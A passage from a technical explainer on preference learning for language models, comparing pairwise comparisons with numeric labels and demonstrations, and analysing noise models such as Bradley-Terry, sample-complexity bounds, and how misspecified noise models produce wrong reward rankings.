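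Linear prediction is much less demanding. Numbers alone give an error of about d/m. Xu and colleagues obtain about 1/m + e^(−n/d) by adding error-free, adaptively chosen comparisons, where n is now the number of comparisons. For the 4,096 features in the earlier example and an error of 0.01, this takes about 100 numbers and 19,000 comparisons instead of 410,000 numbers, again ignoring constants. With randomly chosen comparisons, it would take about 410,000 comparisons. The 100 numbers are needed because doubling every weight leaves every comparison unchanged, so only numbers can set the scale. A lower bound shows that the 1/m term can't be improved.

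This need for a scale depends on the noise model. Under the Bradley-Terry model, how often labellers err reveals the size of the gap between two items' values, so comparisons alone determine the values up to a constant. Xu and colleagues consider it unnatural for a noise assumption to make numeric targets unnecessary. Even if the assumption holds, the resulting gaps are in units of labellers' noise, and converting them into dollars requires known prices.

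The team tested the idea on Airbnb listings in Seattle. Online workers either estimated a listing's nightly price or chose the more expensive of two listings. Direct comparisons were wrong 31.3 per cent of the time, against 41.3 per cent for comparisons calculated from the estimates. Comparing listings was no faster than estimating prices (64 seconds per question against 63), unlike in the experiments by Shah and colleagues. For the same total working time, combining the two kinds of answer still predicted prices better than using estimates alone.

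The workers' estimates were also 25 dollars too low on average. Comparisons can't correct this bias, because raising every price by the same amount doesn't change which listing is more expensive. The few numbers that set the overall price level therefore have to be accurate.

### Safe enough to send

Singh (2021), in *Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, summarises this research as showing that comparisons alone can do as well as numeric feedback when the aim is to find the best option. For classification and regression, comparisons reduce the number of labels needed to what a one-dimensional problem would require. Both claims assume that comparisons are no noisier than labels.

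A reward model can pick the best of several answers using only their order, but a rule such as "send the answer only if it is safe enough" also needs a threshold. Adding a constant to every reward can move answers across that threshold without changing any comparison. If both answers to a prompt are unsafe, the labeller still chooses one, and the record looks the same as when both are safe.

If a reward model ranked answers perfectly by safety, a few class labels would be enough to set the cutoff between safe and unsafe answers. Ten error-free labels would find one unsafe answer among 1,000, whereas checking answers at random would take about 500 on average. But preference data rarely provide such a ranking, because labellers compare only answers to the same prompt. A cutoff that works for cooking questions may be too lenient for medical ones, and detecting this would require class labels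 from both kinds of prompt.

The comparisons must also be about the same quality as the threshold. If labellers choose the more helpful answer, a detailed but dangerous reply may rank above a safe but vague one, and then no threshold on the resulting reward will separate safe answers from unsafe ones. Setting a safety threshold requires data like the yes-or-no labels on harmful advice that OpenAI used to evaluate InstructGPT.

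## What do comparisons add to demonstrations?

Comparisons show that some answers are worse than others, which demonstrations mostly don't show. A demonstration contains far more text, but much of it reflects one writer's choice of words. In a simple statistical model, a noisy comparison provides about a third as much information as a demonstration, while error-free comparisons can provide far more. In experiments with a fixed budget, language models usually did best when trained on some demonstrations and a larger number of comparisons, unless the budget was very small.

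### The size of a preference dataset in bits

When the model being trained writes both outputs, the labeller contributes only the choice, so 100,000 comparisons hold at most 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes, about as much as 2,000 words of plain text. The total would be 4.5 kilobytes at the 0.36 bits per label estimated earlier for InstructGPT's labellers. A ranking of nine outputs holds up to log₂(9!) = 18.5 bits. The rankings for InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts would therefore hold at most 76 kilobytes, even if every prompt had nine outputs.

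Demonstrations contain much more information than comparisons. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the information in training text at about 3 bits per token, where a token is a word or part of one. If InstructGPT's 13,000 demonstrations averaged 200 tokens, they would hold about a megabyte. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes the resulting puzzle that reinforcement learning in general works well even though it often gets a single success or failure for a very long output, while imitation gets a training signal from every token.

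Most of the bits in a demonstration have nothing to do with quality. If a writer picks at random among 1,000 equally good ways to say that Cyril Ramaphosa is president, that choice adds about 10 bits to the demonstration, but they carry no information about what makes an answer good. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) proves a lower bound using prompts with two possible answers each. A demonstration then shows which answer is correct, and so would an error-free comparison, however long the answers are.

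In *sft v rl* (2025), a collection of researchers' views on this question, Rishabh Agarwal argues that confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change a model more than confirming a one-in-ten solution. The first success provides about 20 bits of information and the second 3.3. Because such successes are rare, the average per attempt still stays below the one-bit limit. Susan Zhang points out in the same collection that the limit applies only to a single yes-or-no reward for the whole output. Judging each step separately would provide more information but take people more time.

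Demonstrations can also fail to show whether other answers are correct. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) shows that fitting demonstrations by maximum likelihood can fail at any sample size, even with two possible rewards and two possible answers. Suppose that only answer 0 is correct under one reward, both answers are correct under the other, and every demonstration gives 0. A policy that answers 0 to the prompts it has seen and 1 to all new ones fits the demonstrations perfectly. Always answering 0 would be safer, but it has the same likelihood. Ten comparisons between the answers could distinguish the two rewards, because if both answers were equally good, a labeller would choose 0 all ten times with a probability of only 1 in 1,024.

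### Both kinds of data in the same units

*Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) studies a learner who sees n pairs of samples from an unknown distribution and a choice from each pair. The samples act as demonstrations because they come from the distribution the learner wants to reproduce. A sample's reward is its log-probability under that distribution, so the more probable sample in each pair has the higher reward.

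Take a normal distribution with an unknown mean θ and a standard deviation of 1. The more probable of two samples X and Y is the one closer to θ, and the reward gap is

g = log p(X) − log p(Y) = (X − Y) × (θ − (X + Y)/2).

If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the Fisher information from the choice adds to the information from the samples. Each sample provides 1 unit of information about θ. The derivative of g with respect to θ is X − Y, so the total per pair is

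2 + average of [ σ(g) σ(−g) (X − Y)² ] ≈ 2 + 0.34.

A noisy choice therefore adds about as much information as a third of one more sample. Recording a choice for every pair reduces the standard error by 7 to 8 per cent, as much as collecting 17 per cent more pairs without choices.

Error-free choices are far more informative, because each one shows which side of the pair's midpoint the mean is on. Suppose the true mean is 0 and the first pair is 0.9 and −0.3. The labeller picks −0.3 because it is closer to the mean, so the mean must be below the midpoint, 0.3. If the next pair is −1.1 and 0.7, the labeller picks 0.7, so the mean must be above that pair's midpoint, −0.2. After two choices, the mean must lie between −0.2 and 0.3.

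The ends of this interval are the closest midpoints on either side of the true mean. Midpoints have a density of 1/√π, or 0.56, there, so the closest one on each side is about 1.77/n away on average, and the interval is about 3.5/n long. The table compares the typical error of three estimates, the last of which is the centre of the interval.

| Pairs | Samples alone | Samples and noisy choices | Error-free choices |
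|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 0.013 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.0013 |
| 10,000 | 0.0071 | 0.0065 | 0.00013 |

Using ten times as many pairs cuts the error by a factor of about 3 in the first two columns and by a factor of 10 in the last. Averaging samples gives an error proportional to 1/√n, but the interval depends on the midpoints closest to the mean, and their distance from it shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

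No method can beat that rate by more than a constant factor. Two possible means that are 1/n apart lead to the same choices unless a midpoint falls between them, and for large n there is a 57 per cent chance that none does. The samples hardly help distinguish means this close. Jourdan and colleagues prove the general version with Assouad's lemma, which combines many such tests between two candidates. Fano's inequality, used earlier for noisy comparisons, doesn't work here because one error-free choice can rule out a candidate, which makes the Kullback-Leibler divergence infinite.

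To reach the fast rate, the learner also has to discard every value of θ that conflicts with any choice. One way is to average the samples and, if the average conflicts with the choices, move it to the nearest value that doesn't. For normal distributions with known variance, the result is never further from the true θ than the plain average. The logistic loss used by reward models and DPO instead treats every choice as possibly wrong, so the estimation error shrinks as 1/√n even when no choice is wrong.

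With more dimensions, it takes more pairs to see the benefit. For a normal distribution in d dimensions, the fast method's guaranteed error is on the order of d^(3/2)/n, ignoring logarithms, while the lower bound is d/n. Samples alone give √(d/n). The fast method's guarantee is therefore better than the rate for samples alone only after about d² pairs, or nearly 17 million for the 4,096 features in the earlier example.

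Simulations with up to 10,000 pairs showed the fast rate in one dimension. In 20 dimensions, an arbitrary value that fitted all the choices was a poor estimate when there were few pairs, while the corrected average always did better than using samples alone. The estimator for noisy choices did slightly worse than using samples alone, although the theory predicts a small gain. The team takes this as a sign of how little can be inferred about finite data from large-sample results.

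### Where ordinary preference tuning differs

In this model, both samples come from the target distribution, whereas in preference tuning the outputs usually come from the current policy or another model, neither of which is the policy developers want. Jourdan and colleagues describe their setting as the limit of repeated rounds in which each model generates the outputs for the next, provided those rounds converge on the target. They don't claim their method would work for training a real language model.

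Labellers also make mistakes, and they tend to make them on the pairs that are most useful to the fast method. These pairs have a midpoint close to θ, so by the formula for g their reward gap is close to zero. A single wrong choice can exclude the true mean.

The method also requires knowing the form of the distribution, and for some forms choices provide no information. Every exponential distribution gives smaller values a higher probability, so an error-free labeller always picks the smaller sample, whichever exponential distribution the samples came from. Language models present a further difficulty because text is discrete. If there were only two possible outputs, error-free choices would show which was more probable, but not whether its probability was 60 or 90 per cent.

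DPO changes the calculation too, because its implied reward subtracts the log-probability under the reference policy. If the reference is a normal distribution with mean θ₀ and the same variance, the gap becomes

(X − Y) × (θ − θ₀).

The midpoint drops out, so an error-free choice shows only whether θ is above or below θ₀, and further error-free choices add no information.

Finally, the model assumes that the most probable output is also the best. People may often write mediocre answers and still recognise a better one, which gives comparisons an advantage that this model leaves out.

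### Is judging easier than producing?

The same difference between judging and producing may apply to neural networks. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, use it to explain why training with a reward model often works better than applying DPO directly to the same comparisons. The data-processing inequality implies that neither the reward model nor new outputs from the policy can add information about human preferences. They prove that the two methods would give the same policy if training were exact and the reward model and policy could represent the same rewards.

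In practice they did not. The team trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, first with ordinary DPO. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked the summaries, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same as the team varied the amount of preference data.

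Suppose, for example, that a maze has 100 cells and known walls but an unknown exit. A rule for judging routes needs only the position of the exit, which takes log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 bits. A rule for producing routes must give a direction in every cell, which can take up to 200 bits if there are four directions. But only 100 sets of shortest routes are worth considering, one for each possible exit. Someone who learns the exit from comparisons can calculate the directions without more data. Swamy and colleagues suggest that a reward model narrows the search for a policy in the same way.

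They tested this idea by making it about as hard to judge a summary as to write one. For two-word summaries, the online method gained only about one percentage point. It gained nothing when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference. A model that can judge by ROUGE-L has to know the reference for every post, so it could just write out the reference. These results support the explanation, though two-word summaries may also leave little room for improvement. That objection is weaker for ROUGE-L, because another pass of ordinary DPO still raised the score slightly.

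However, both methods in these experiments learned from comparisons, so the results don't show that comparisons are better than demonstrations. Developers can also fit a reward model to demonstrations and train a policy on it, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. If judging is easier to learn, this approach should benefit too, and the advantage would come from the reward model rather than from the type of data.

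The explanation also depends on how neural networks learn. A reward model and a policy of the same size can represent equally many functions, so classical theory predicts that they need equally many examples. Swamy and colleagues therefore have to assume that networks can learn simpler functions from fewer examples. The implicit reward model that DPO produces often ranks new answers less accurately than a separate reward model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) challenges the related claim that this happens because good answers are hard to produce. It presents evidence that an implicit reward model can judge answers well without being able to produce good ones, and finds that these models generalize less well to changes in wording.

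### Spending the same money on each

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) tested demonstrations against comparisons in more than 1,000 training runs. They used models with up to eight billion parameters on summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics. Each run used up to 20,000 examples. The share of demonstrations ranged from none to all, and the remaining examples were comparisons for DPO.

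With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. As the total grew beyond that, increasing the share of comparisons gave better results. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples (1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons) worked as well as 20,000 (15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons).

Comparisons alone worked much less well, especially in mathematics, where the untrained model often answered with a single word or phrase and no working. Starting with demonstrations, using less than 10 per cent of the budget, improved results on analytical tests by 15 to 20 per cent. The researchers suggest this was because DPO penalises large departures from the reference policy, and a few demonstrations move that policy to the right format. Comparisons also can't teach a model to include working if both answers in every pair include it, just as pairs of answers of equal length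 can't reveal a preference about length.

These results assume that demonstrations and comparisons cost the same. Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per comparison to produce the mathematics data with GPT-4o. For human work, they cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison. They then varied the price of a demonstration from ten times that of a comparison to one fifth of it. At most of these prices, it was better to spend more on comparisons after buying some initial demonstrations. Demonstrations were the better purchase only when the budget was small or when they cost much less than comparisons.

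The pairs in the experiment came from existing datasets or from other models, so the text of the preferred answer can also teach the model, as a demonstration does. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the value of the choice alone, and the one-bit limit doesn't cover what the model learns from that text.

A later experiment shows how much the source of the text may matter. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (*Human or Synthetic?*, 2026) compared human preference data, which cost an estimated $1.30 per pair, with synthetic pairs, which one language model wrote and another judged for one or two cents. They trained each model to imitate the preferred answers and then applied DPO to the same pairs. For helpfulness, $400 bought 307 human pairs or about 39,000 synthetic ones, and synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget up to $1,000. At $13,000, human data overtook the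 best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summarisation, human data never caught up. The synthetic answers came from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, so the trained models may have gained more from training on its text than from the choices between its answers.

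## How does the assumed noise change the number of comparisons needed?

Noise makes it slower to find out which of two outputs is better, but without noise, comparisons can't show how much better it is. As the reward gap between the outputs widens, it takes fewer comparisons to learn which is better but exponentially more to estimate the size of the gap. Published guarantees differ greatly, partly because some require estimating the size of each gap and others only its direction.

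### Noise as the source of magnitude

Suppose A's reward is 0.5 higher than B's, and C's is 2 higher than D's. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose A over B 62 per cent of the time and C over D 88 per cent of the time. If 100 labels on each pair split in those proportions, the estimated reward gaps are log(62/38) = 0.49 and log(88/12) = 1.99.

Without noise, A and C each win all 100 of their comparisons, whether the gap between the options is 0.001 or 1,000. The first label on each pair shows which option is preferred, and the other 99 add no information. With noise, a majority vote needs 43 labels on the first pair and 3 on the second to reduce the chance of a wrong answer to 5 per cent.

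*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) ranks sources of data by how much ambiguity remains after unlimited observations. By that standard, comparisons with logistic noise are less ambiguous than error-free ones, because they reveal how much better one option is as well as which is better. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) repeats a warning that such results depend heavily on the exact form of the noise.

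Noise carries information about the size of a reward gap only when errors become rarer as the gap widens. If labellers instead pick the wrong output one time in four on every pair, A and C each win about 75 comparisons out of 100, and the two gaps again look the same. To use the information about size, a developer has to know the link function and its scale, because doubling both the rewards and the spread of the noise leaves every choice probability unchanged.

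An experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) isolates the slowing effect of noise by using the same starting weights and comparisons with two sets of labels, one noiseless and one drawn from the Bradley-Terry model. Noise reversed 33.6 per cent of the 300,000 labels. If every pair had that error rate, each label would carry 0.08 bits of information about which output was better. Results with the noisy labels still followed the same square-root-logarithmic trend, with a slightly looser fit. The paper's theory predicts this trend for noisy labels only with larger numbers of comparisons. The researchers suggest that the noise needs more data to average out before the trend emerges cleanly.

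### The cost of a wide reward range

Under Bradley-Terry, the Fisher information about a reward gap D is p(1 − p), as shown earlier. This is close to e^(−D) once D exceeds about 3, so estimating D with a standard error of 0.2 takes about 25e^D comparisons, or 550,000 at a gap of 10. Under the Thurstone model, with a Gaussian error of standard deviation 1.7, it takes roughly a billion, because Gaussian errors large enough to reverse the choice are much rarer than logistic ones. The choice probabilities under the two models never differ by more than one percentage point, yet at this gap the number of comparisons needed differs by a factor of nearly 2,000.

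Guarantees for estimated rewards therefore usually assume a maximum reward range and include a factor that depends on it. In the bounds of Shah and colleagues, this factor widens the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the error. Under Bradley-Terry, a range of 4 raises the upper bound at least 200-fold and reduces the lower bound 14-fold, compared with nearly equal rewards. The d/n rate still holds, but the bounds confine the actual error to a much wider interval.

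Without a limit on the range, the worst-case error is infinite. Shah and colleagues prove this by considering the case where the better output wins all n comparisons. The record is then the same whether the gap is 5 or 5,000, so the true gap could exceed any method's estimate by any amount. The probability of this record is at least 1 in 2ⁿ however large the gap is, so the average error has no upper limit.

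### When the size of a large gap matters

A developer who only wants the better output doesn't need to know whether the gap is 5 or 5,000. More generally, Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same outcome.

RLHF's penalised objective does use the size of the reward gap, since the best policy multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(reward/β). Large gaps therefore have to be known accurately when the reference policy rarely gives good answers. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives two outputs equally often, the best policy gives the worse output 0.03 per cent of the time if the gap is 8 and 0.005 per cent if it is 10, a difference that hardly matters. But if the reference policy gives the better output only once for every 10,000 times it gives the worse one, the best policy gives the better output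 23 per cent of the time with a gap of 8 and 69 per cent with a gap of 10.

A wide range also causes real difficulty when the comparisons are lopsided. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the exponential factor in earlier guarantees to the step

error in reward ≈ error in choice probability / slope of the link function.

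The slope is tiny when one output nearly always wins. Suppose two good answers have rewards of 10 and 9, and people compare each of them only with a poor answer whose reward is 0. The good answers win 99.995 and 99.988 per cent of the time. Telling which is better with a 5 per cent chance of error takes roughly 75,000 comparisons for each good answer. If people compare the two good answers directly, the better one wins 73 per cent of the time and 11 comparisons are enough.

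Several training methods created such lopsided pairs by matching the current policy's output with one from the weaker reference policy. Chen and colleagues prove that developers can avoid the exponential factor if they can collect new comparisons during training, as the section on getting a good policy explains. Other researchers had conjectured that the factor was unavoidable.

### Why clear preferences help

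A margin condition limits how many decisions are close to 50–50. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, consider how often people choose the best answer to a prompt over some other answer. They assume that the share of prompts where this probability is less than ½ + t is at most

c × t^(α/(1 − α)),

where c is a constant and α lies between 0 and 1. At α = ½ the limit is proportional to t, so halving t halves the share of prompts that can be that close. At α = 0.8 it is proportional to t⁴, so halving t cuts the share to a sixteenth. As α approaches 1, close decisions disappear.

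A margin helps because errors in estimated rewards often don't change which answer the developer picks. Suppose every estimated gap is within ε of the truth. The developer can then pick the wrong answer only where the true gap is at most ε, and loses at most ε each time. The average loss is proportional to ε² if the share of such prompts is proportional to ε, and to ε⁵ if the share is proportional to ε⁴.

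A neural network doesn't guarantee that every estimate is within ε, so Luo and colleagues work with the mean squared error of the rewards. They bound the regret, meaning the average reward lost by choosing the answer with the highest estimated reward, by a constant times

(mean squared error)^(1/(3 − 2α)).

The power is 1/3 without a margin, 1/2 at α = 1/2 and close to 1 for very clear preferences. These powers are conservative, because even without a margin the loss on each prompt is at most the sum of the errors in two rewards, which gives a power of 1/2.

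For a network trained on N comparisons, the resulting regret bound shrinks as

N^(−k/((d + 2k)(3 − 2α))),

apart from logarithms. Here d is the number of inputs and k measures the smoothness of the true reward function, roughly how many times it can be differentiated. With 10 inputs and k = 5, halving the bound takes 4,096 times as many comparisons without a margin, 256 times as many at α = ½ and 16 times as many as α approaches 1. With the 4,096 features of the earlier example, it would take more than 10²⁰⁰ times as many even for the clearest preferences. The theorem therefore can't explain why reward models for language work with realistic amounts of data, unless the reward really depends on far fewer inputs.

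The result covers both Bradley-Terry and Thurstone, but it assumes a known link function, bounded rewards and a comparison graph with no bottleneck. It also requires a network whose depth grows with the amount of data. Under Bradley-Terry, the constants still grow exponentially with the reward range, so a dataset with very large gaps can have a better power of N but a worse constant.

Luo and colleagues tested the effect of ambiguous labels on artificial data with 10 inputs and 16,384 training comparisons. They replaced the true choice probability with a random value between 0.4 and 0.6 for 10 to 80 per cent of the comparisons. Regret rose with the share replaced, and they suggest that filtering out ambiguous pairs may be necessary. But the replaced labels were almost unrelated to the rewards, even for pairs with a large reward gap. The test therefore shows that careless labelling does harm,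 but it does not support discarding pairs that really are close. Under Bradley-Terry, careful labels on close pairs carry the most information about the size of the gap.

A margin helps much more with learning which output people prefer than with learning how strongly they prefer it. In *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, Zhang, Shi and Zhou (2025) study a similar condition for class labels and prove matching upper and lower bounds. Their setting covers comparisons if the task is to classify which output in a pair is better. With 10 inputs and k = 5, halving the excess classification error takes 16 times as much data without a margin. It takes 5.7 times as much if the share of cases within a given distance of 50–50 is proportional to that distance, and twice as much if no cases are close to 50–50. However, the same condition generally doesn't make the logistic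 loss, which measures how accurate the estimated probabilities are, fall faster. A developer may quickly learn that people prefer output A and still need many more labels to tell a 90 per cent preference from a 95 per cent one.

### Guarantees for a particular problem

A worst-case bound has to hold for the closest decisions the model allows. Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, instead ask how fast regret falls on one fixed problem as the data grow. With two answers and n labels, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a majority vote picks the wrong one to

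exp(−2n(p − ½)²),

where p is the probability of choosing the better answer. For a small gap Δ, p − ½ is about Δ/4 and the limit becomes exp(−nΔ²/8). The error falls exponentially because the majority can be wrong only if a large part of the labels depart from their expected split.

Chen and Tan extend this to many prompts and answers, with rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Their bound on the average regret is

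exp(−n/(C × H)), where H = the largest value of γ/Δ² over all prompts and inferior answers.

C is a constant, Δ is the reward gap between an answer and the best one, and γ measures how poorly the data cover the difference between them. With just two answers, γ is 1 and H is 1/Δ². If comparisons of those two answers make up 1 per cent of a larger dataset and no other comparison gives information about the gap, γ is 100. For a gap of 0.2, H is then 2,500 instead of 25. A lower bound of the same form shows that no method can fundamentally improve on this dependence on H.

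*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) reaches a similar result for an algorithm that fits no reward model. The algorithm needs comparisons in inverse proportion to the square of a gap in choice probability, so it needs four times as many for a 55–45 split as for a 60–40 split.

These bounds are consistent with the worst-case rate of 1/√n that Chen and Tan prove for the same algorithm. The table shows the average reward lost by following a majority vote between two answers. The last column uses the gap that makes the loss largest for each number of labels.

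| Labels | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 0.02 | Hardest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.032 | 0.0092 | 0.034 (at a gap of 0.15) |
| 1,000 | 0.00015 | 0.0075 | 0.011 (at a gap of 0.05) |
| 10,000 | about 10⁻²⁴ | 0.0032 | 0.0034 (at a gap of 0.015) |

The loss soon becomes negligible when the gap Δ is 0.2, but it barely changes at first when Δ is 0.02, because it starts to fall exponentially only once n is large compared with 1/Δ², which is 2,500 for the smaller gap. The gap with the largest loss shrinks as n grows, and the loss at that gap falls only as 1/√n.

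The exponential guarantee is hard to use for language models. It holds only for "sufficiently large" n, requires a single best answer to every prompt, and depends on the hardest prompt through H. Among tens of thousands of prompts, some will have two almost equally good answers, and these weaken the guarantee even though choosing the worse answer barely lowers the reward. The constants also depend on the reward range. One step in the lower-bound proof bounds the divergence between two candidate sets of rewards to within a factor of e^(6R), where R is the largest absolute reward, and this factor is about 160,000 for R = 2.

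In a simulation with two prompts and ten answers to each, Chen and Tan's algorithm did worse than a method by Zhu and colleagues with small samples, but better with more than about 150 comparisons. The rewards were exactly linear in five known features, so the result is weak evidence about larger problems.

### Different rates from the same labels

Even for one pair, the rate depends on what the developer wants to know. The next table uses a gap of 0.5 under Bradley-Terry. The third row assumes a penalty of β = 1 and a reference policy that produces each of the two outputs equally often.

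| Quantity | 100 labels | 400 labels | Shrinks as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 0.21 | 0.10 | 1/√n |
| Squared error of the gap | 0.043 | 0.011 | 1/n |
| Average shortfall in the penalised objective | 0.005 | 0.00125 | 1/n |
| Chance of picking the worse output | 0.6% | about 3 in 10 million | exponentially |

The shortfall is roughly proportional to the squared error because the penalised objective is flat at its peak, so a small mistake in the policy lowers it very little. For this pair, an error of e in the gap lowers the objective by about p(1 − p)e²/2. The average squared error is 1/(n p(1 − p)), so p(1 − p) cancels and the shortfall is about 1/(2n) at any gap. The exponential factor disappears here because the policy is least sensitive to the gap where the labels carry the least information about it. If the reference policy rarely gives the better output, these two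 effects no longer cancel.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves a related result for a policy that collects comparisons as it learns. The policy's total shortfall over T rounds grows only as log T, because the shortfall in round t is proportional to 1/t. The bound includes a factor exponential in the inverse of the penalty weight, so it is weak when the penalty is small. This fast rate is for the penalised objective and doesn't imply that the rewards become known as quickly. The 1/n rate in the previous section had a different cause, since each error-free choice ruled out part of the range of possible means.

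### What each noise model allows

The table shows how the limits differ under the assumptions so far. Here n is the number of labels on one pair, and d is the number of outputs. The rates for rewards refer to average squared error over well-connected comparisons.

| Noise model | What unlimited comparisons reveal | Error in picking the better of two outputs | Error in the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
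| Bradley-Terry, known scale | Order and gap sizes | Falls exponentially in n, faster for wide gaps | d/(number of comparisons), with constants that worsen exponentially with the range |
| Thurstone, known scale | Order and gap sizes | Falls exponentially in n, faster for wide gaps | The same rate, with constants that worsen faster still |
| Same flip rate for every pair, below 50% | Order only | Falls exponentially in n, equally fast for all gaps | Doesn't vanish |
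| One unknown link function for all pairs | Order, and which gaps are wider | Falls exponentially in n, faster for wide gaps | Doesn't vanish in general |
| No noise | Order only | Zero after one label | Doesn't vanish |

Choice probabilities give some information about the sizes of the gaps between outputs even when the link function is unknown. Suppose people choose A over B 62 per cent of the time, B over C 88 per cent and A over C 92 per cent. If a wider gap always gives a higher probability, B and C must be further apart than A and B. But the A-B and B-C gaps could be 0.5 and 2, as under Bradley-Terry, or 1 and 1.1 with a link function that rises steeply between those values. Comparisons among more outputs narrow the possibilities, because the same link function has to fit all of them.

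That restriction disappears if each pair can have its own attention factor β and default η, as in the model by Xing described earlier. Any list of rewards can then fit any set of choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. For example, a 62 per cent preference for A has log-odds of about 0.5. A reward list in which B is better by 3 fits this if β is 1 and labellers have a default of 3.5 in favour of A. If the defaults are known to be zero, the direction of each preference is informative again, but labels still give only the product of β and the reward gap, and a larger reward model can't separate the two.

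## What does a reward model learn when the noise model is wrong?

When the noise model is wrong, a reward model learns the rewards that best fit people's choices on the pairs they compared. Those rewards can put two outputs in the wrong order even if most people chose correctly on every pair, and more comparisons of the same kind don't correct the mistake. Some departures from the Bradley-Terry model show up as inconsistencies in the data, but others, such as a consistent bias toward long answers, look the same as a real preference.

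### An exact test for Bradley-Terry

If people choose A over B with probability p, the log-odds of that choice are log(p/(1 − p)). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds equal the reward gap between A and B, so they must sum to zero around any cycle. In the earlier example, the odds were 2 to 1 for A over B, 3 to 1 for B over C and 6 to 1 for A over C, so going from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.69 + 1.10 − 1.79 = 0. If people chose A over C at only 4 to 1, the sum would be 0.41, and no list of rewards could reproduce all three probabilities. This can happen even when the majority choices give a consistent ranking, as they do here, with A first, B second and C third.

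Xing proves that, on a connected comparison graph, rewards can reproduce the choice probabilities exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle. If such rewards exist, each log-odds is the difference between two rewards, and these differences cancel around a cycle. Conversely, if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle, we can set one output's reward to 0 and every other output's reward to the sum of the log-odds along a path from the first output to it. All paths to an output give the same sum, so the rewards are consistent.

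A graph without cycles, such as the star or the path described earlier, passes automatically. So does any dataset with just two answers per prompt, unless the reward model links prompts through shared features. Passing is therefore weak evidence for Bradley-Terry when there are few cycles to check.

### How correct majorities produce a wrong ranking

Comparison data have a meaning even if no underlying rewards exist. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the probability that each output wins when a given pair is compared. The data define this for every pair that people compared and for no others. A Bradley-Terry fit minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between these probabilities and its own predictions, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. When the log-odds are small, this is approximately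 a weighted least-squares problem:

minimise the sum over pairs of (share of comparisons) × (log-odds − fitted reward gap)².

In Xing's example of what can go wrong, three items A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The log-odds of choosing A over B and A over C are both e, a small positive number, and the log-odds of choosing B over C are 5e, so most people choose the better item in every pair. In Xing's model, this pattern arises when labellers pay much more attention to the difference between B and C than to the other two differences.

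The log-odds sum to e + 5e − e = 5e around the cycle, so no rewards fit exactly. Let C's fitted reward be 0, A's be x and B's be y. If all three pairs are equally common, the fit minimises

(x − y − e)² + (x − e)² + (y − 5e)².

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2x − y = 2e and 2y − x = 4e, so x = 8e/3 and y = 10e/3, and B now ranks above A. The fit spreads the surplus of 5e evenly around the cycle, which moves each gap by 5e/3. This is more than the original gap of e between A and B. The last two columns below give the exact results for e = 0.4, where the order is still wrong.

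| Pair | True gap | Log-odds | Fitted gap, small e | People choosing the first, e = 0.4 | Fitted probability, e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | e | −2e/3 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | e | 8e/3 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 5e | 10e/3 | 88% | 75% |

The ranking also depends on which pairs the developer selects, even when people's preferences stay the same. For small e, A ranks first if the A–B pair appears more than twice as often as each of the others. If the developer omits the A–C pair, there is no cycle, and the fitted rewards for A, B and C are 6e, 5e and 0, which is the right order. Omitting the A–B pair instead gives e, 5e and 0, which wrongly puts B above A.

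More data make the mistake more likely. At e = 0.4, the large-sample formula predicts that B will rank ahead of A in about 77 per cent of datasets with 300 comparisons and 99 per cent of those with 3,000. A larger reward model doesn't help either, because it still has to give each of the three outputs a single reward.

A reward model ranks two outputs correctly if its error in estimating their reward gap is smaller than the true gap. Pukdee and colleagues use this to bound the share of pairs in the wrong order. If 5 per cent of true gaps are below 1 and the mean squared error of the fitted gaps is 0.04, at most 4 per cent of pairs can have an error of 1 or more, so at most 9 per cent can be in the wrong order. If the reward model is too inflexible to represent the true rewards, their error bound also includes a term for the misfit that more comparisons don't remove, even when labellers follow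 Bradley-Terry exactly. Part of that term is larger when the comparison graph is poorly connected. *Mind the Gap* (2026) extends guarantees of this kind to labellers who don't follow Bradley-Terry, again with extra terms for the misfit.

### Do real votes fail the test?

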